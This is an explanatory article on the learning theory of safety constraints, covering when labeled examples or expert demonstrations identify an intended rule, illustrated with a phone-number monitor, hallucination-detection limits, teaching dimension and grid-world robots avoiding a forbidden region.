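# When examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior identify the intended safety constraint

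## What it means for examples to identify a constraint

A safety constraint is a rule that forbids some of a system's behavior, however useful that behavior would be for the task. For example, a warehouse robot must stay out of the area where people work, and a customer-service chatbot must not print phone numbers. Engineers can sometimes write such a rule down exactly, but often they cannot, because people follow it by habit and with many exceptions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of cars merging on a highway, where a short gap is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather but dangerous at speed or in bad weather. Researchers therefore try to learn constraints from examples. These may be single behaviors that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, or *demonstrations*, which are records of an expert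 doing the task well while respecting the constraint.

A learned rule can match every example and still differ from the rule people had in mind. Whether this can happen depends on the examples and on which rules the learning algorithm can consider. In simple cases, one can check this by hand.

### Candidates and the consistent set

Let X be the set of everything the system might do: every text a chatbot could output, say, or every path a robot could drive. The *intended constraint* is a function c∗ that gives each behavior in X one of two values, acceptable or unacceptable. People may be able to apply c∗ case by case without being able to state it. The *learned constraint* is the function that the algorithm ends up with, and the algorithm picks it from a set H of *candidate constraints* (the hypothesis class, in the literature). If the data D are pairs (x, y) of a behavior and its label,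 the *consistent set* holds the candidates that match all of them:

V(D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D }

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell described this set, known as the version space, in 1982. Each new example can only remove candidates from it. If c∗ is in H and the labels are correct, c∗ is never removed.

Suppose a company wants a *monitor*, a separate classifier that judges a model's outputs, and the intended constraint is "no phone numbers". Assume that phone numbers have ten digits, as in North America. Staff label a few thousand chatbot replies. Every phone number in these replies is written in digits, and the replies without a phone number contain no numbers. Let H contain only four candidates.

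| Candidate constraint | Phone number in digits | No number | Ten-digit order number | Phone number spelled out in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phone numbers in any form (intended) | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| No ten-digit numbers | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | acceptable |
| No phone numbers written in digits | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
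| No run of ten digits, in figures or in words | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The staff's labels cover only the phone numbers in digits and the replies without numbers. All four candidates match those labels, so V(D) is still all of H, and a thousand more replies like them would not remove any candidate. Labeling an order number acceptable or a spelled-out phone number unacceptable would rule out "No ten-digit numbers". The company needs both labels to leave only the intended constraint, because "no phone numbers written in digits" correctly allows order numbers and "no run of ten digits" correctly forbids spelled-out phone numbers.

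The order number is a *near-boundary example*, one that a small change would move across the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. "Your order is 4155550132" is acceptable, but changing it to "Call me on 4155550132" makes it unacceptable. "No run of ten digits, in figures or in words" is a *conservative* constraint because it forbids every phone number but also forbids order numbers, which the intended constraint allows.

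The choice of H matters as much as the labels. Take the intended constraint out of the table and add the order number to the data. Only "no phone numbers written in digits" is left, and it is wrong. A sole survivor is the intended constraint only if the intended constraint was a candidate in the first place. (A spelled-out phone number would then empty the consistent set, which at least reveals that something was missing.)

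Putting every possible rule into H does not help either. If X has N behaviors, there are 2^N ways to sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. Labels on k different behaviors leave 2^(N−k) rules that fit the examples, and exactly half of those rules classify any given unlabeled behavior as acceptable. With an unrestricted H, the examples therefore don't determine the label of any other behavior. Any generalization comes from what the designers assumed when they chose the candidate rules.

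### How much the examples can settle

*Exact identification* means that V(D) contains only c∗. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that finitely many labels can achieve this if and only if there is a finite set of behaviors such that every rival candidate differs from c∗ on at least one of them. In the phone-number case, the order number and the spelled-out phone number form such a set. The labels can arrive in any order, as long as every behavior eventually appears.

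For some constraints, no finite set of examples rules out every alternative. Yang and colleagues construct a case that is easy to restate in terms of behaviors. Suppose there are infinitely many behaviors, and H contains the rule "everything is allowed" and, for each behavior, a rule that forbids only that behavior. If everything really is allowed, then after a million labels, all "acceptable", infinitely many of the rules that forbid a single behavior still fit. An algorithm that tries "everything is allowed" first will be right from the start, but only by guessing, because the labels never rule out all the alternatives.

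Examples can also identify a rule that the learner fails to find. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested language models on 48 artificial rules over inputs with seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, where at most three or four attributes mattered. The researchers gave the models 100 or 200 labeled examples per rule, after checking that these ruled out every rival rule that behaved differently. The four models, open-weight systems from 2024 and early 2025, predicted new labels with 67 to 83 percent accuracy, but when asked for the rule itself, they almost never stated it correctly. They named nearly every attribute as relevant, and the rules they wrote down scored between 50 and 63 percent on a test where guessing scores 50. The examples were sufficient, since a much smaller model trained both to predict labels and to state rules recovered 97 percent of the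 rules of the kind it had practiced on. Identification therefore depends on the data and the candidate rules, and whether a given algorithm finds the identified rule has to be tested separately.

A constraint often doesn't need to be identified exactly. It is also *identifiable* in a useful sense when the remaining candidates differ only in cases that don't matter. If the company's monitor reads a form field that accepts digits but not letters, then "no phone numbers in any form" and "no phone numbers written in digits" are the same rule for its purposes. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make this precise in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by treating two functions as equivalent when they agree on every input in a set drawn from the setting where the system will run. Which differences matter depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) study how to infer people's goals from their behavior. In *Partial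 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they note that an imitator can do well with the wrong account of a person's goals, but somebody who wants to understand the person cannot. The purpose can also change, and if the form starts accepting letters, the two phone-number rules are no longer equivalent.

Under *partial identification*, the members of V(D) classify some behaviors the same way and others differently. If c∗ is in H, it is also in V(D), so the classifications shared by all members match c∗ and are safe to use. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this idea to robots. The method divides the space into cells, assumes that one cell is safe, and uses a solver to check whether any candidate still fits the data. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. In the paper's small grid world, a few candidates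 remained that no further demonstration could have separated. A monitor built this way could block what every consistent candidate forbids, pass what every one allows, and send the disputed outputs to a person. A system that picks one member of V(D) loses the information about which outputs are disputed.

### What unlimited labels from one source leave open

So far we have assumed that someone chooses the examples, but more often they come in bulk from one source, such as last year's chats. Suppose the labelers draw behaviors independently from this source, modeled as a probability distribution P, and label them without error. For a candidate h, let E be the set of behaviors on which h and c∗ differ. With probability 1, unlimited labels from P rule out h if and only if P(E) > 0.

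The chance that n draws all miss E is (1 − P(E))^n. If P(E) is greater than zero, this shrinks toward zero as n grows, so a label eventually contradicts h and rules it out. If P(E) is zero, the draws miss E with probability 1, and h matches all the labels however many draws we take. The candidates that remain are therefore those that differ from c∗ only on a set that has probability zero under P.

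Now take a second distribution Q, and suppose that some set A has probability zero under P and probability one under Q. Let h′ be a candidate that equals c∗ outside A and gives the opposite verdict everywhere inside it. Both c∗ and h′ have zero error under P, but they disagree on every input from Q. The labels from P are the same whether people intended c∗ or h′, so any algorithm must return the same learned constraint in both cases. On each input in A, that constraint matches one of the two and contradicts the other. Its error rates under Q in the two cases therefore add up to 100 percent, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

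In the running example, P is the chat log, where every ten-digit number is a phone number. Q might be the warehouse's emails, each with a ten-digit order number and none with a phone number. The intended constraint passes all the emails and "no ten-digit numbers" blocks all of them, although both scored perfectly on the chats. The emails are *off-distribution*, meaning they are a kind of input the examples did not cover. A chat model that starts to act as an agent similarly encounters inputs that its examples did not cover.

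The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the same argument among its impossibility results. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that even with all the labeled data from P and all the unlabeled inputs from Q, no method can estimate every classifier's error rate on Q unless that information leaves only one possible labeling of the inputs from Q. The company could not estimate its monitor's error rate on the emails from the chat labels, however many unlabeled emails it had.

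This depends on h′ being in H. If the designers know that order numbers never count as phone numbers, they can remove from H the candidates that treat the two alike, and the chat labels then determine more of the constraint. If they don't know this, someone has to label an email.

### Test error and sample size

Developers usually judge a classifier by its error on held-out examples, which are labeled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. This error estimates P(E) for the learned constraint. An error of zero suggests that P(E) is small but gives no information about A. Yang and colleagues note that a model can fit five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented this pattern in practical systems, including medical imaging and language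 processing. The same training procedure could return many predictors that had equally strong held-out scores but behaved very differently in use.

Even under P alone, a monitor can have a low error rate and still miss every violation of one kind. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a spelled-out phone number. A monitor that has learned "no phone numbers written in digits" misses all of these replies but is still 99.9 percent accurate.

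More data would help in that case. If one example in a thousand contains a spelled-out number, labeling about 3,000 random examples gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the source contains no spelled-out numbers, labeling more examples from it does not help. Yang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When H is finite and the training distribution gives every behavior some probability, a large enough sample brings the error below any chosen level on any later distribution. When the training distribution leaves behaviors out, this guarantee can fail at every sample size, even if infinitely many different behaviors remain available for training.

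Developers can search for informative examples instead of waiting for them to appear. Lee and colleagues describe an image classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, which may have learned to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds. One labeled picture of a cow in a desert would show which. Their method trains several classifiers that all fit the training data, finds the new inputs on which they disagree most, and asks for labels on those. In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, four labels from the new setting helped this method more than 128 helped two methods that simply continued training on them. However, the method can only search the inputs it has, so someone must first think to collect pictures from the desert.

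### Labels and demonstrations

Unlike a label, which covers one behavior, a demonstration also gives indirect evidence about many others. The expert was trying to achieve something, so if they passed up an available course of action with a higher reward, they presumably had a reason.

*Inverse constraint learning* uses this to recover the constraint that an expert obeys while maximizing a known reward. *Inverse optimization*, the broader field, starts from solutions that somebody found best and infers the problem's objective or constraints.

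Write d for the demonstration and r for the reward. If the expert acted optimally, two things follow:

- d is acceptable.
- Every possible behavior with a reward higher than r(d) is unacceptable.

A human support agent tries to close each case in as few messages as possible. When a customer asks for the technician's number, the agent could type it in one message but instead takes three to walk the customer through logging in to a protected page. If the agent really is minimizing messages, typing the number must be forbidden, and so must spelling it out in words, which would also have taken one message. The demonstration therefore resolves a question that thousands of chat labels left open, without anyone having to break the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the idea to simulated robots.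 Its method learns a model of how the robot moves, uses the model to generate variations on the expert's path that would have earned more reward, and trains on these as examples of unacceptable behavior.

The inference needs more assumptions than a label does, because one has to know both the reward and how good the expert is. If the agent also earns a bonus for visits to the protected page, the three messages need no constraint to explain them. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, which is why work in this area usually takes the reward as given. Chou and colleagues allow for an expert whose cost, here the number of messages, is up to 1 + δ times the lowest possible. Only alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are then certainly unacceptable. If the agent uses at most 50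 percent more messages than necessary, the threshold is two messages, and the one-message reply still counts as forbidden. If the agent may use three times as many as necessary, the threshold drops to one, and the demonstration no longer shows that the one-message reply is forbidden. Skalse and Abate stress that no such model fits real people exactly, and an error in the model of the expert can lead to an error in the inferred constraint.

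An unacceptable example is also less informative when the behavior has many steps. A forbidden path through a building, for instance, shows only that at least one point along it is off limits. Chou and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by changing the demonstrated path at a single point. If the new path is more efficient, the changed point must be off limits.

Demonstrations also contain no evidence about limits on things the expert had no wish to do. The support agent never prints another customer's phone number, but doing so would not have closed a case any faster, so the agent would behave the same way with or without a rule against it. A limit is an *active constraint* when the best permitted behavior runs up against it, so that removing the limit would change the behavior. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum, assign a limit c(x) ≤ 0 a multiplier λ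 ≥ 0 and require that λ · c(x) = 0. If the expert stays strictly inside the limit, c(x) is below zero, so λ must be zero and the constraint drops out of the equations that relate the demonstration to the reward.

Learning methods have to fill such gaps with a built-in preference. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that these methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior. For the support agent, the smallest set forbids giving out a number that the customer asked for but permits printing a stranger's number, because no demonstration required a rule against printing one. One labeled reply would correct this error.

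## Detecting false statements from correct examples alone, or from both kinds

Correct statements are easier to collect than false ones. An encyclopedia contains millions of them, while experts would have to find and mark errors to build a comparable collection of false ones. A developer who wants a monitor for *hallucinations*, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce, might therefore want to train it on correct statements alone. The intended constraint is then "say only true things", and every example is acceptable. Decades before today's language models, learning theorists worked out when this kind of training can succeed, which depends on the candidate constraints.

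### Gold's model

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of strings, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles explain in their survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (2007). We can read that set as the outputs a constraint allows. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. It receives an endless sequence of examples, one at a time, and names a candidate after each. It *identifies* the set *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A collection of candidates is identifiable only if a single learner can do this for every candidate in it, whatever the order of the examples.

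Gold considered two kinds of data. A *text* contains only members of the set, in any order and with any repetitions, and every member eventually appears. An *informant* contains every possible string, each labeled as inside or outside the set.

Acceptable examples alone can rule out a candidate constraint only if it forbids something acceptable. A candidate that allows everything the intended constraint allows, and also some behavior the intended constraint forbids, will fit every acceptable example, however many are given. Acceptable examples can therefore show that a learned constraint is too strict but not that it is too lax, and being too lax is the more dangerous error in a safety constraint.

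An obvious response is to guess the smallest set that fits. Gold showed that neither this nor any other strategy works for a very simple collection. Number the possible outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the candidates be all finite sets of numbers plus the set of all numbers. Take any learner that succeeds on the finite sets. We can then build a text that defeats it:

1. Show it 1 over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {1}, so at some point the learner must guess {1}.
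2. Then show it 2 over and over. By the same reasoning, it must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. Do the same with 3, 4 and every later number.

The finished text contains every number, so the right answer is the infinite set. But the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer. If the collection didn't include the infinite set, the learner could guess the set of examples seen so far, which would be correct once every member of the target set had appeared.

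An informant removes the difficulty by supplying both acceptable and unacceptable examples. The learner guesses "all numbers" until it receives its first unacceptable example, and from then on guesses the set of numbers labeled acceptable so far. Labels of both kinds are enough to identify the right candidate on any numbered list, provided the learner can check whether a string belongs to a candidate. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right one, and each eventually conflicts with some label.

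### When acceptable examples are enough

Dana Angluin found the exact dividing line in 1980. Her condition requires every candidate L to have a *telltale*, a finite set T of its members such that no other candidate fits between the two:

there is no candidate L′ with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

Once all of T has appeared, every candidate smaller than L is out. The learner can then guess the first candidate on its list that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale has appeared in full. Lange and colleagues sketch why this works. The guess eventually settles on some candidate L, whose telltale T lies inside the true set K, while K lies inside L. Since K is itself a candidate, the condition rules out that it is smaller than L, so the two are equal. (A computer program also needs a procedure for listing the telltales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026)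 notes that their mere existence is not enough.)

In Gold's collection, each finite set is its own telltale. The set of all numbers has none, because any finite T is itself a smaller candidate. Suppose instead that the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The single number 6 is a telltale for the multiples of 6, since any candidate that contains 6 also contains every multiple of 6. A learner that takes the greatest common divisor of the examples and guesses the multiples of that number will eventually be right.

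Any finite list of candidates also meets the condition, including the four phone-number rules. Suppose the company collects only acceptable replies, and these eventually include an order number. The intended rule, "no phone numbers in any form", and the laxer "no phone numbers written in digits" both still fit, and no acceptable reply will ever rule out either one. Angluin's learner still correctly guesses the intended rule, because the telltale of the laxer one includes a spelled-out phone number and none has appeared. The guess is reliable only if every acceptable kind of reply eventually appears. If spelled-out numbers were allowed but no support agent ever wrote one, the learner would forbid them by mistake.

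### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the truth

A monitor might be able to notice errors without working out the whole truth. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setup, each candidate is a possible world, represented by the set of statements true in it. K is the set for the actual world, and G is the set of all statements the language model can produce. At each step the detector receives one more true statement, may check whether particular statements belong to G, and reports whether the language model hallucinates. The correct report is "no" if G lies entirely inside K and "yes" if any statement in G is false. The detector succeeds if all its reports are correct from some point on.

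The paper proves that such a detector exists for a collection of candidates if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit from true statements. Building a detector from an identification algorithm is straightforward. At step t, the detector takes the algorithm's current guess at K and checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all statements. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is correct and the check has reached the first false statement in G, if there is one, the reports stay correct.

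The other direction of the proof uses a detector to build an identifier. The examples rule out any candidate that leaves out a true statement once that statement appears, but they never rule out a strict superset of K. The identifier therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a language model's output. A strict superset of K contains false statements, so the detector eventually reports hallucination. The identifier picks the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples and passes the detector, and this choice is eventually K.

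To see why hallucinations can't be detected from true statements alone, suppose that either every statement on a list is true or exactly one is false, and that a language model can produce all of them. We show the detector true statements one at a time but hold back the first on the list. If we never showed that statement, it would be the false one, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, we show the statement, hold back the next one that hasn't yet appeared, and repeat the process. In the end every statement has appeared and all of them are true, but the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely often.

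Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the sets of multiples and state that no detector exists for them. This is a mistake, because those sets meet Angluin's condition. A detector can compare the model's outputs with the multiples of the greatest common divisor. The theorem does not depend on this example.

Producing true statements is easier than checking someone else's. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any numbered list of infinite candidate sets, an algorithm can learn from a text alone to generate new members of the true set. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), generation is easier because it doesn't require finding the set's boundary. A generator only has to stay within some infinite part of the set, while identification requires all of it. In the collection above, the generator can always output a statement further down the list than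 any it has seen or produced. At most one statement is false, so the generator makes at most one error. Acceptable examples can therefore support a conservative system that stays within behavior known to be safe, even where they cannot support a monitor that judges everything another system does.

### What labeled errors add

In the second half of the paper, the detector receives every possible statement, each correctly labeled true or false. Detection then works for every numbered list of candidates, using a simple rule. The detector reports a hallucination once it receives a statement labeled false that belongs to G. If the model can produce a false statement, the detector eventually receives that statement with its label. If the model can't produce one, the detector never raises a false alarm.

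Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, and they point to experiments in which explicitly labeled errors improved hallucination detectors. The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because its detector never generalizes. The detector doesn't use the list of candidates and only waits until someone labels as false a statement that the model can produce. This works because the theorem assumes that the labels eventually cover everything. If the experts label false dates but never false citations, the detector will never flag a model whose only errors are false citations.

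The impossibility result also depends on how the task is set up. It applies only to models with infinitely many possible outputs. If G is finite, true statements alone are enough, because the detector can report a hallucination until every statement in G has appeared in the text, then stop. This whitelist is correct in the limit for any collection, though in practice it would reject nearly every new sentence. The detector must also be right in every candidate world and for every order of the examples, and a single false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as failure. For future work, the paper suggests the less demanding task of detecting only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

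Other simplifications favor the detector, which has unlimited computing power and error-free examples. Every statement is plainly true or false, and K is on the list. Karbasi and colleagues argue that impossibility even under these conditions suggests that real detectors face a harder task. They leave open whether detection is possible when some negative labels are wrong. Earlier work on identification is somewhat encouraging. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes positive results for streams in which each corrupted string stays within a fixed distance of a correct one.

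### What "in the limit" leaves out

Even the positive theorems guarantee little about a monitor trained on a given amount of data. They guarantee that the errors stop after finitely many examples, but they don't bound how many. The number can depend on which candidate is true and on the order of the examples. Lange and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always determine whether a learner has reached its final guess. In Gold's collection, a learner that has seen only the numbers 1 to 5 for a million steps may see a 6 next.

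Lecture notes by Shafer (2021), also titled *Language Identification in the Limit*, present these limitations as a motivation for *probably approximately correct* learning, the definition that largely replaced Gold's. Leslie Valiant introduced it in the 1980s. It requires the learner to use a finite random sample to find a rule that, with high probability, has a small error. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples a detector needs as an open question. In some simple cases, one can calculate how many labeled examples a learner needs, and the number depends heavily on who chooses them.

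### A threshold on 1,000 severity grades

Suppose a scoring system grades the severity of every reply from 1 to 1,000. The intended constraint allows all grades up to some threshold and forbids all higher ones. There are 1,001 candidate constraints, counting "allow everything" and "forbid everything". Say the true threshold is 620.

Someone who knows this needs only two labels, one marking 620 as acceptable and one marking 621 as unacceptable. The first label rules out every threshold below 620, and the second rules out every threshold above it. Both are necessary, because a threshold of 619 would fit the second label alone and a threshold of 621 would fit the first alone.

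A learner that can ask for labels can find an unknown threshold by binary search. If it asks about grade 500 and is told that this is acceptable, it next asks about a grade near 750. Each answer removes about half of the remaining candidates, so 1,001 candidates take at most 10 questions. The people who answer judge at most 10 replies and don't need to know where the threshold is.

If the labeled grades are drawn at random, with all grades equally likely, exact identification requires drawing both 620 and 621. Each draw has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, so the first takes 500 draws on average. The other then has a 1 in 1,000 chance per draw, so it takes another 1,000 on average. The average total is 1,500 draws, but a 95 percent chance of drawing both requires about 3,700.

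An approximate answer takes far fewer labels. After 100 random labels, the gap between the highest grade known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be unacceptable contains about 19 grades on average, or 2 percent of the scale. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) states that, for a threshold on a line, the error after n labels is roughly proportional to 1/n with random examples and to 1/2^n with halving, while a teacher needs only two examples in total.

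Acceptable examples alone would also identify this threshold in the limit, since grade 620 is a telltale. A learner that always guesses the highest acceptable grade so far is right once 620 appears, but it cannot rule out that 621 will appear later.

The efficient methods have little protection against mistakes. If someone wrongly labels grade 500 unacceptable, the halving search never tests a higher grade again. All the later answers are correct and consistent, and the search ends with a threshold of 499.

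### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, generalize the two-label case. Their teacher knows the right candidate and picks examples so that any learner that fits the labels must arrive at it. The *teaching dimension* of H is the number of labels this takes for the candidate that is hardest to teach:

TD(H) = max over c in H of min { |T| : V(T) = {c} }

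Here T is a set of correctly labeled examples and V(T) is its consistent set. For the severity grades the teaching dimension is 2.

Some larger collections also have short teaching sets. Suppose a monitor scores replies on d scales, and a reply is acceptable if each score lies between a lower and an upper limit. The acceptable replies then form a box. Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2d labels are enough to identify it, two for opposite corners of the box and one for a point just outside each of its 2d faces. With five scales, that is 12 labels, no matter how finely each scale is divided.

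Rules that combine conditions with "and" also take few examples to identify. Suppose a reply has eight yes-or-no attributes, and the rule forbids a reply only if it contains a phone number, names the owner and lacks the owner's consent. The teacher first shows two forbidden replies that meet all three conditions and differ in each of the other five attributes, which proves that those five don't matter. The teacher then shows three acceptable replies, each identical to the first forbidden one except that it fails one condition, which proves that every condition is necessary. These five labels single out the rule among all "and" rules on the eight attributes, although the attributes can combine in 256 ways. Developers of language models also use near-boundary examples like the three acceptable replies, in the form of paired prompts.

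A teaching set can be short only if each label can eliminate many rivals. On the severity scale, the label on 620 eliminates 620 lower thresholds because the grades are ordered. Yang and colleagues' collection, which contains "everything is allowed" and, for each behavior, a rule that forbids only that behavior, has no such order. If there are N behaviors and everything is allowed, each label eliminates only one rival, so even a perfect teacher needs N labels.

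The same collection is very easy to learn approximately. Its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of behaviors that the candidates can label in every possible way, is only 1. A low VC dimension means that a modest random sample is enough for a low error. Even a learner that answers "everything is allowed" is wrong about at most one behavior. But if that behavior is catastrophic, the learner is unsafe despite its low error.

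Richer classes tend to have this problem because they can represent exceptions. If H contains the intended constraint and also, for every behavior, a copy of it with the verdict on that one behavior reversed, then the teacher must label every behavior. A neural network large enough to memorize individual cases can come close to this. Letting the learner ask its own questions doesn't help, since Goldman and Kearns show that in the worst case it needs at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. Even where a short teaching set exists, finding the shortest one means ruling out every rival with as few labels as possible. This is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Always choosing the label that contradicts the most remaining rivals produces a set within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

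If the designers know that at least one behavior is forbidden, they can remove "everything is allowed" from the candidate rules. The teaching dimension then drops from N to 1, because one label, on the forbidden behavior, identifies the rule. But the teacher has to know which behavior that is. A learner that has to find it by asking may need N − 1 questions.

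## A grid world with a forbidden region

An expert's detours show where the forbidden region is, so learning from demonstrations doesn't require a teacher who can identify and label forbidden behavior. In 2018, Chou and colleagues turned this idea into a method for robots that move through a space with an unknown forbidden region.

The learner has the robot's possible moves, the start and goal of each task, and the quantity the expert minimizes, such as path length, but not the location of the forbidden region. If the expert always takes the shortest permitted path, every shorter path between the same two points must cross that region. The region stays the same across tasks, so the learner can combine demonstrations with different starts and goals.

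### From detours to forbidden cells

The method first collects trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration. On a small grid, a computer can list them all. In continuous space there are infinitely many, so the method samples them with *hit-and-run*, which treats each trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. From the current point, hit-and-run moves a random distance in a random direction, staying within the set of lower-cost trajectories that the robot could follow, and then repeats from the new point. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set.

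Next, the method divides the space into cells. Each cell z has a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The data impose two kinds of conditions:

- For each demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0.
- For each cheaper path, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

Finding values that meet all the conditions is an *integer program*, a problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each solution is a member of the consistent set.

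Suppose four cells lie in a row: the start, a, b and the goal. The expert walks around a and b in two diagonal steps and one straight step, a path of length about 3.8. The only shorter path is the direct one through a and b, which has length 3. The conditions require O(a) + O(b) ≥ 1, so at least one of the two cells is forbidden.

To test whether a is certainly forbidden, the method adds the condition O(a) = 0 and runs the solver again. The solver finds a solution in which b is forbidden, so a is still uncertain. If the expert walks through b during another task, O(b) must be 0, and adding O(a) = 0 leaves no solution, which proves that a is forbidden. The method repeats the test for every cell that no demonstration has visited and labels only the cells that are forbidden in every solution "guaranteed unsafe".

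If the expert is optimal and the region's edges line up with the grid, every guaranteed cell is forbidden. But the list may be incomplete, so a robot that avoids only these cells could still enter a forbidden one. A robot that can't take that risk has to follow a conservative rule and stay on cells the expert has visited. On a grid, only a visit can prove that a cell is allowed, because marking another unvisited cell as forbidden never violates either kind of condition.

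### Which step was at fault

A more efficient path shows that at least one of its cells is forbidden, but not which. If the path visits ten cells, and the first and last are known to be allowed, it rules out only the candidates that allow all eight cells in between. That is one in 2^8, or 256, of all the ways to mark the grid. Labeling a whole trajectory unacceptable without saying where it went wrong provides equally little information. Working out which step made the trajectory unacceptable is the problem of *credit assignment*.

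Chou and colleagues get around this problem by changing only one step of the demonstration. A lower-cost path made this way has only one point that could be forbidden, so it can rule out half of the candidates. The method can also replace a short stretch of the demonstration. When a path's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, lowering the cost of one stretch always lowers the total, so the sampler can work on that stretch alone.

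The robot must be physically able to make the change. A robot on a grid can usually step into a neighboring cell and return to its route, but a fast-moving car can't shift its position at one instant and leave the rest of its path unchanged. If the dynamics allow only one path from the start to the goal, the demonstration proves nothing about what is forbidden.

### The five-by-five example

The paper's smallest example is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. The robot can move to any of the eight neighboring cells, and the expert minimizes path length. There are initially 2^25 candidate forbidden regions, about 33.6 million. Chou and colleagues counted how many remained after each of four demonstrations, with and without using the shorter paths the expert passed up.

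| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using only the demonstrated paths | Candidates left, adding the inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Without the inferred paths, each newly visited cell halves the number of candidates. After four demonstrations the expert has visited 17 cells, which leaves eight unvisited cells and 2^8 = 256 candidates. The demonstrated paths alone can't show that any of the eight is forbidden.

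With the inferred paths, three candidates remain. One forbids all eight cells, which always fits, and the other two each allow a different cell. Six cells are therefore certainly forbidden, and so is at least one of the other two, though in fact both are.

No further task can settle the matter, because no shorter path crosses only one of the two uncertain cells. These counts fit the following layout, where dots are allowed cells, # marks a cell that is certainly forbidden, and x and y are the uncertain ones:

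```
. . . . .
. # . # .
. # x # .
. # y # .
. . . . .
```

The only allowed cell next to x is the notch above it. A path that enters x from the notch and avoids the other forbidden cells has to return to the notch, so it never saves distance. The allowed cells next to y are the three below it, and walking straight along them is shorter than stepping up into y and down again. A path from the notch straight down to the bottom row is much shorter than the way around the U, but it crosses both x and y.

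Labeling both x and y would determine which of the three candidates is the intended constraint. If the robot takes shortest paths between the other cells, it behaves the same under all three, so the labels aren't needed. They matter if it may have to stop at x or y, for example to deliver something there.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) uses another grid example to show why its method learns a constraint instead of a penalty for entering certain cells. An expert starts below a forbidden wall and takes ten steps around its left end to a goal that is only two steps away through the wall. A penalty of 9 for the wall cell directly ahead explains the detour, since crossing there would save only eight steps. But the penalties in the example shrink toward the ends of the wall, down to 3 at the right edge of the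 grid. A robot that starts in the bottom right corner therefore walks through the wall, incurring a penalty of 3 to save eight steps. With the same demonstration, the constraint method can be used to prove that every cell of the wall is forbidden, whatever the start and goal.

### Only the outer shell can be certain

Even an unlimited number of demonstrations may leave most of a forbidden region unproven. Let A be the region, and suppose the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that:

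guaranteed unsafe states ⊆ { x in A : the distance from x to the boundary of A is at most Δx }

In other words, only an outer shell of the region, one time step thick, can ever be learned as certainly forbidden.

The proof follows from the credit-assignment problem. A path with a lower objective value shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. To identify a particular state as forbidden, the learner must know that every other state on the path is allowed, including those just before and after it. The forbidden state is therefore at most one step from an allowed state, and the boundary of A lies between the two. In continuous time the steps become infinitely short, so the shell shrinks to the boundary.

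The shell would be enough for a robot that only has to stay out of the region. If it starts outside and moves at most Δx per step, it can't reach the interior without first landing in the shell. A faster robot could jump over the shell and land somewhere that the demonstrations had not proved to be forbidden.

The theorem gives an upper limit, and the method often can't prove even the whole shell. Under path length, long straight edges are a problem for the same reason as y in the U, because no shortcut enters the region for only a single step. In a finer version of the U-shape experiment, the guaranteed cells covered much less than the true region. When the researchers added a preference for solutions in which neighboring cells have the same status, the solver recovered the U without error, but this result has no guarantee because it depends on the assumption behind that preference.

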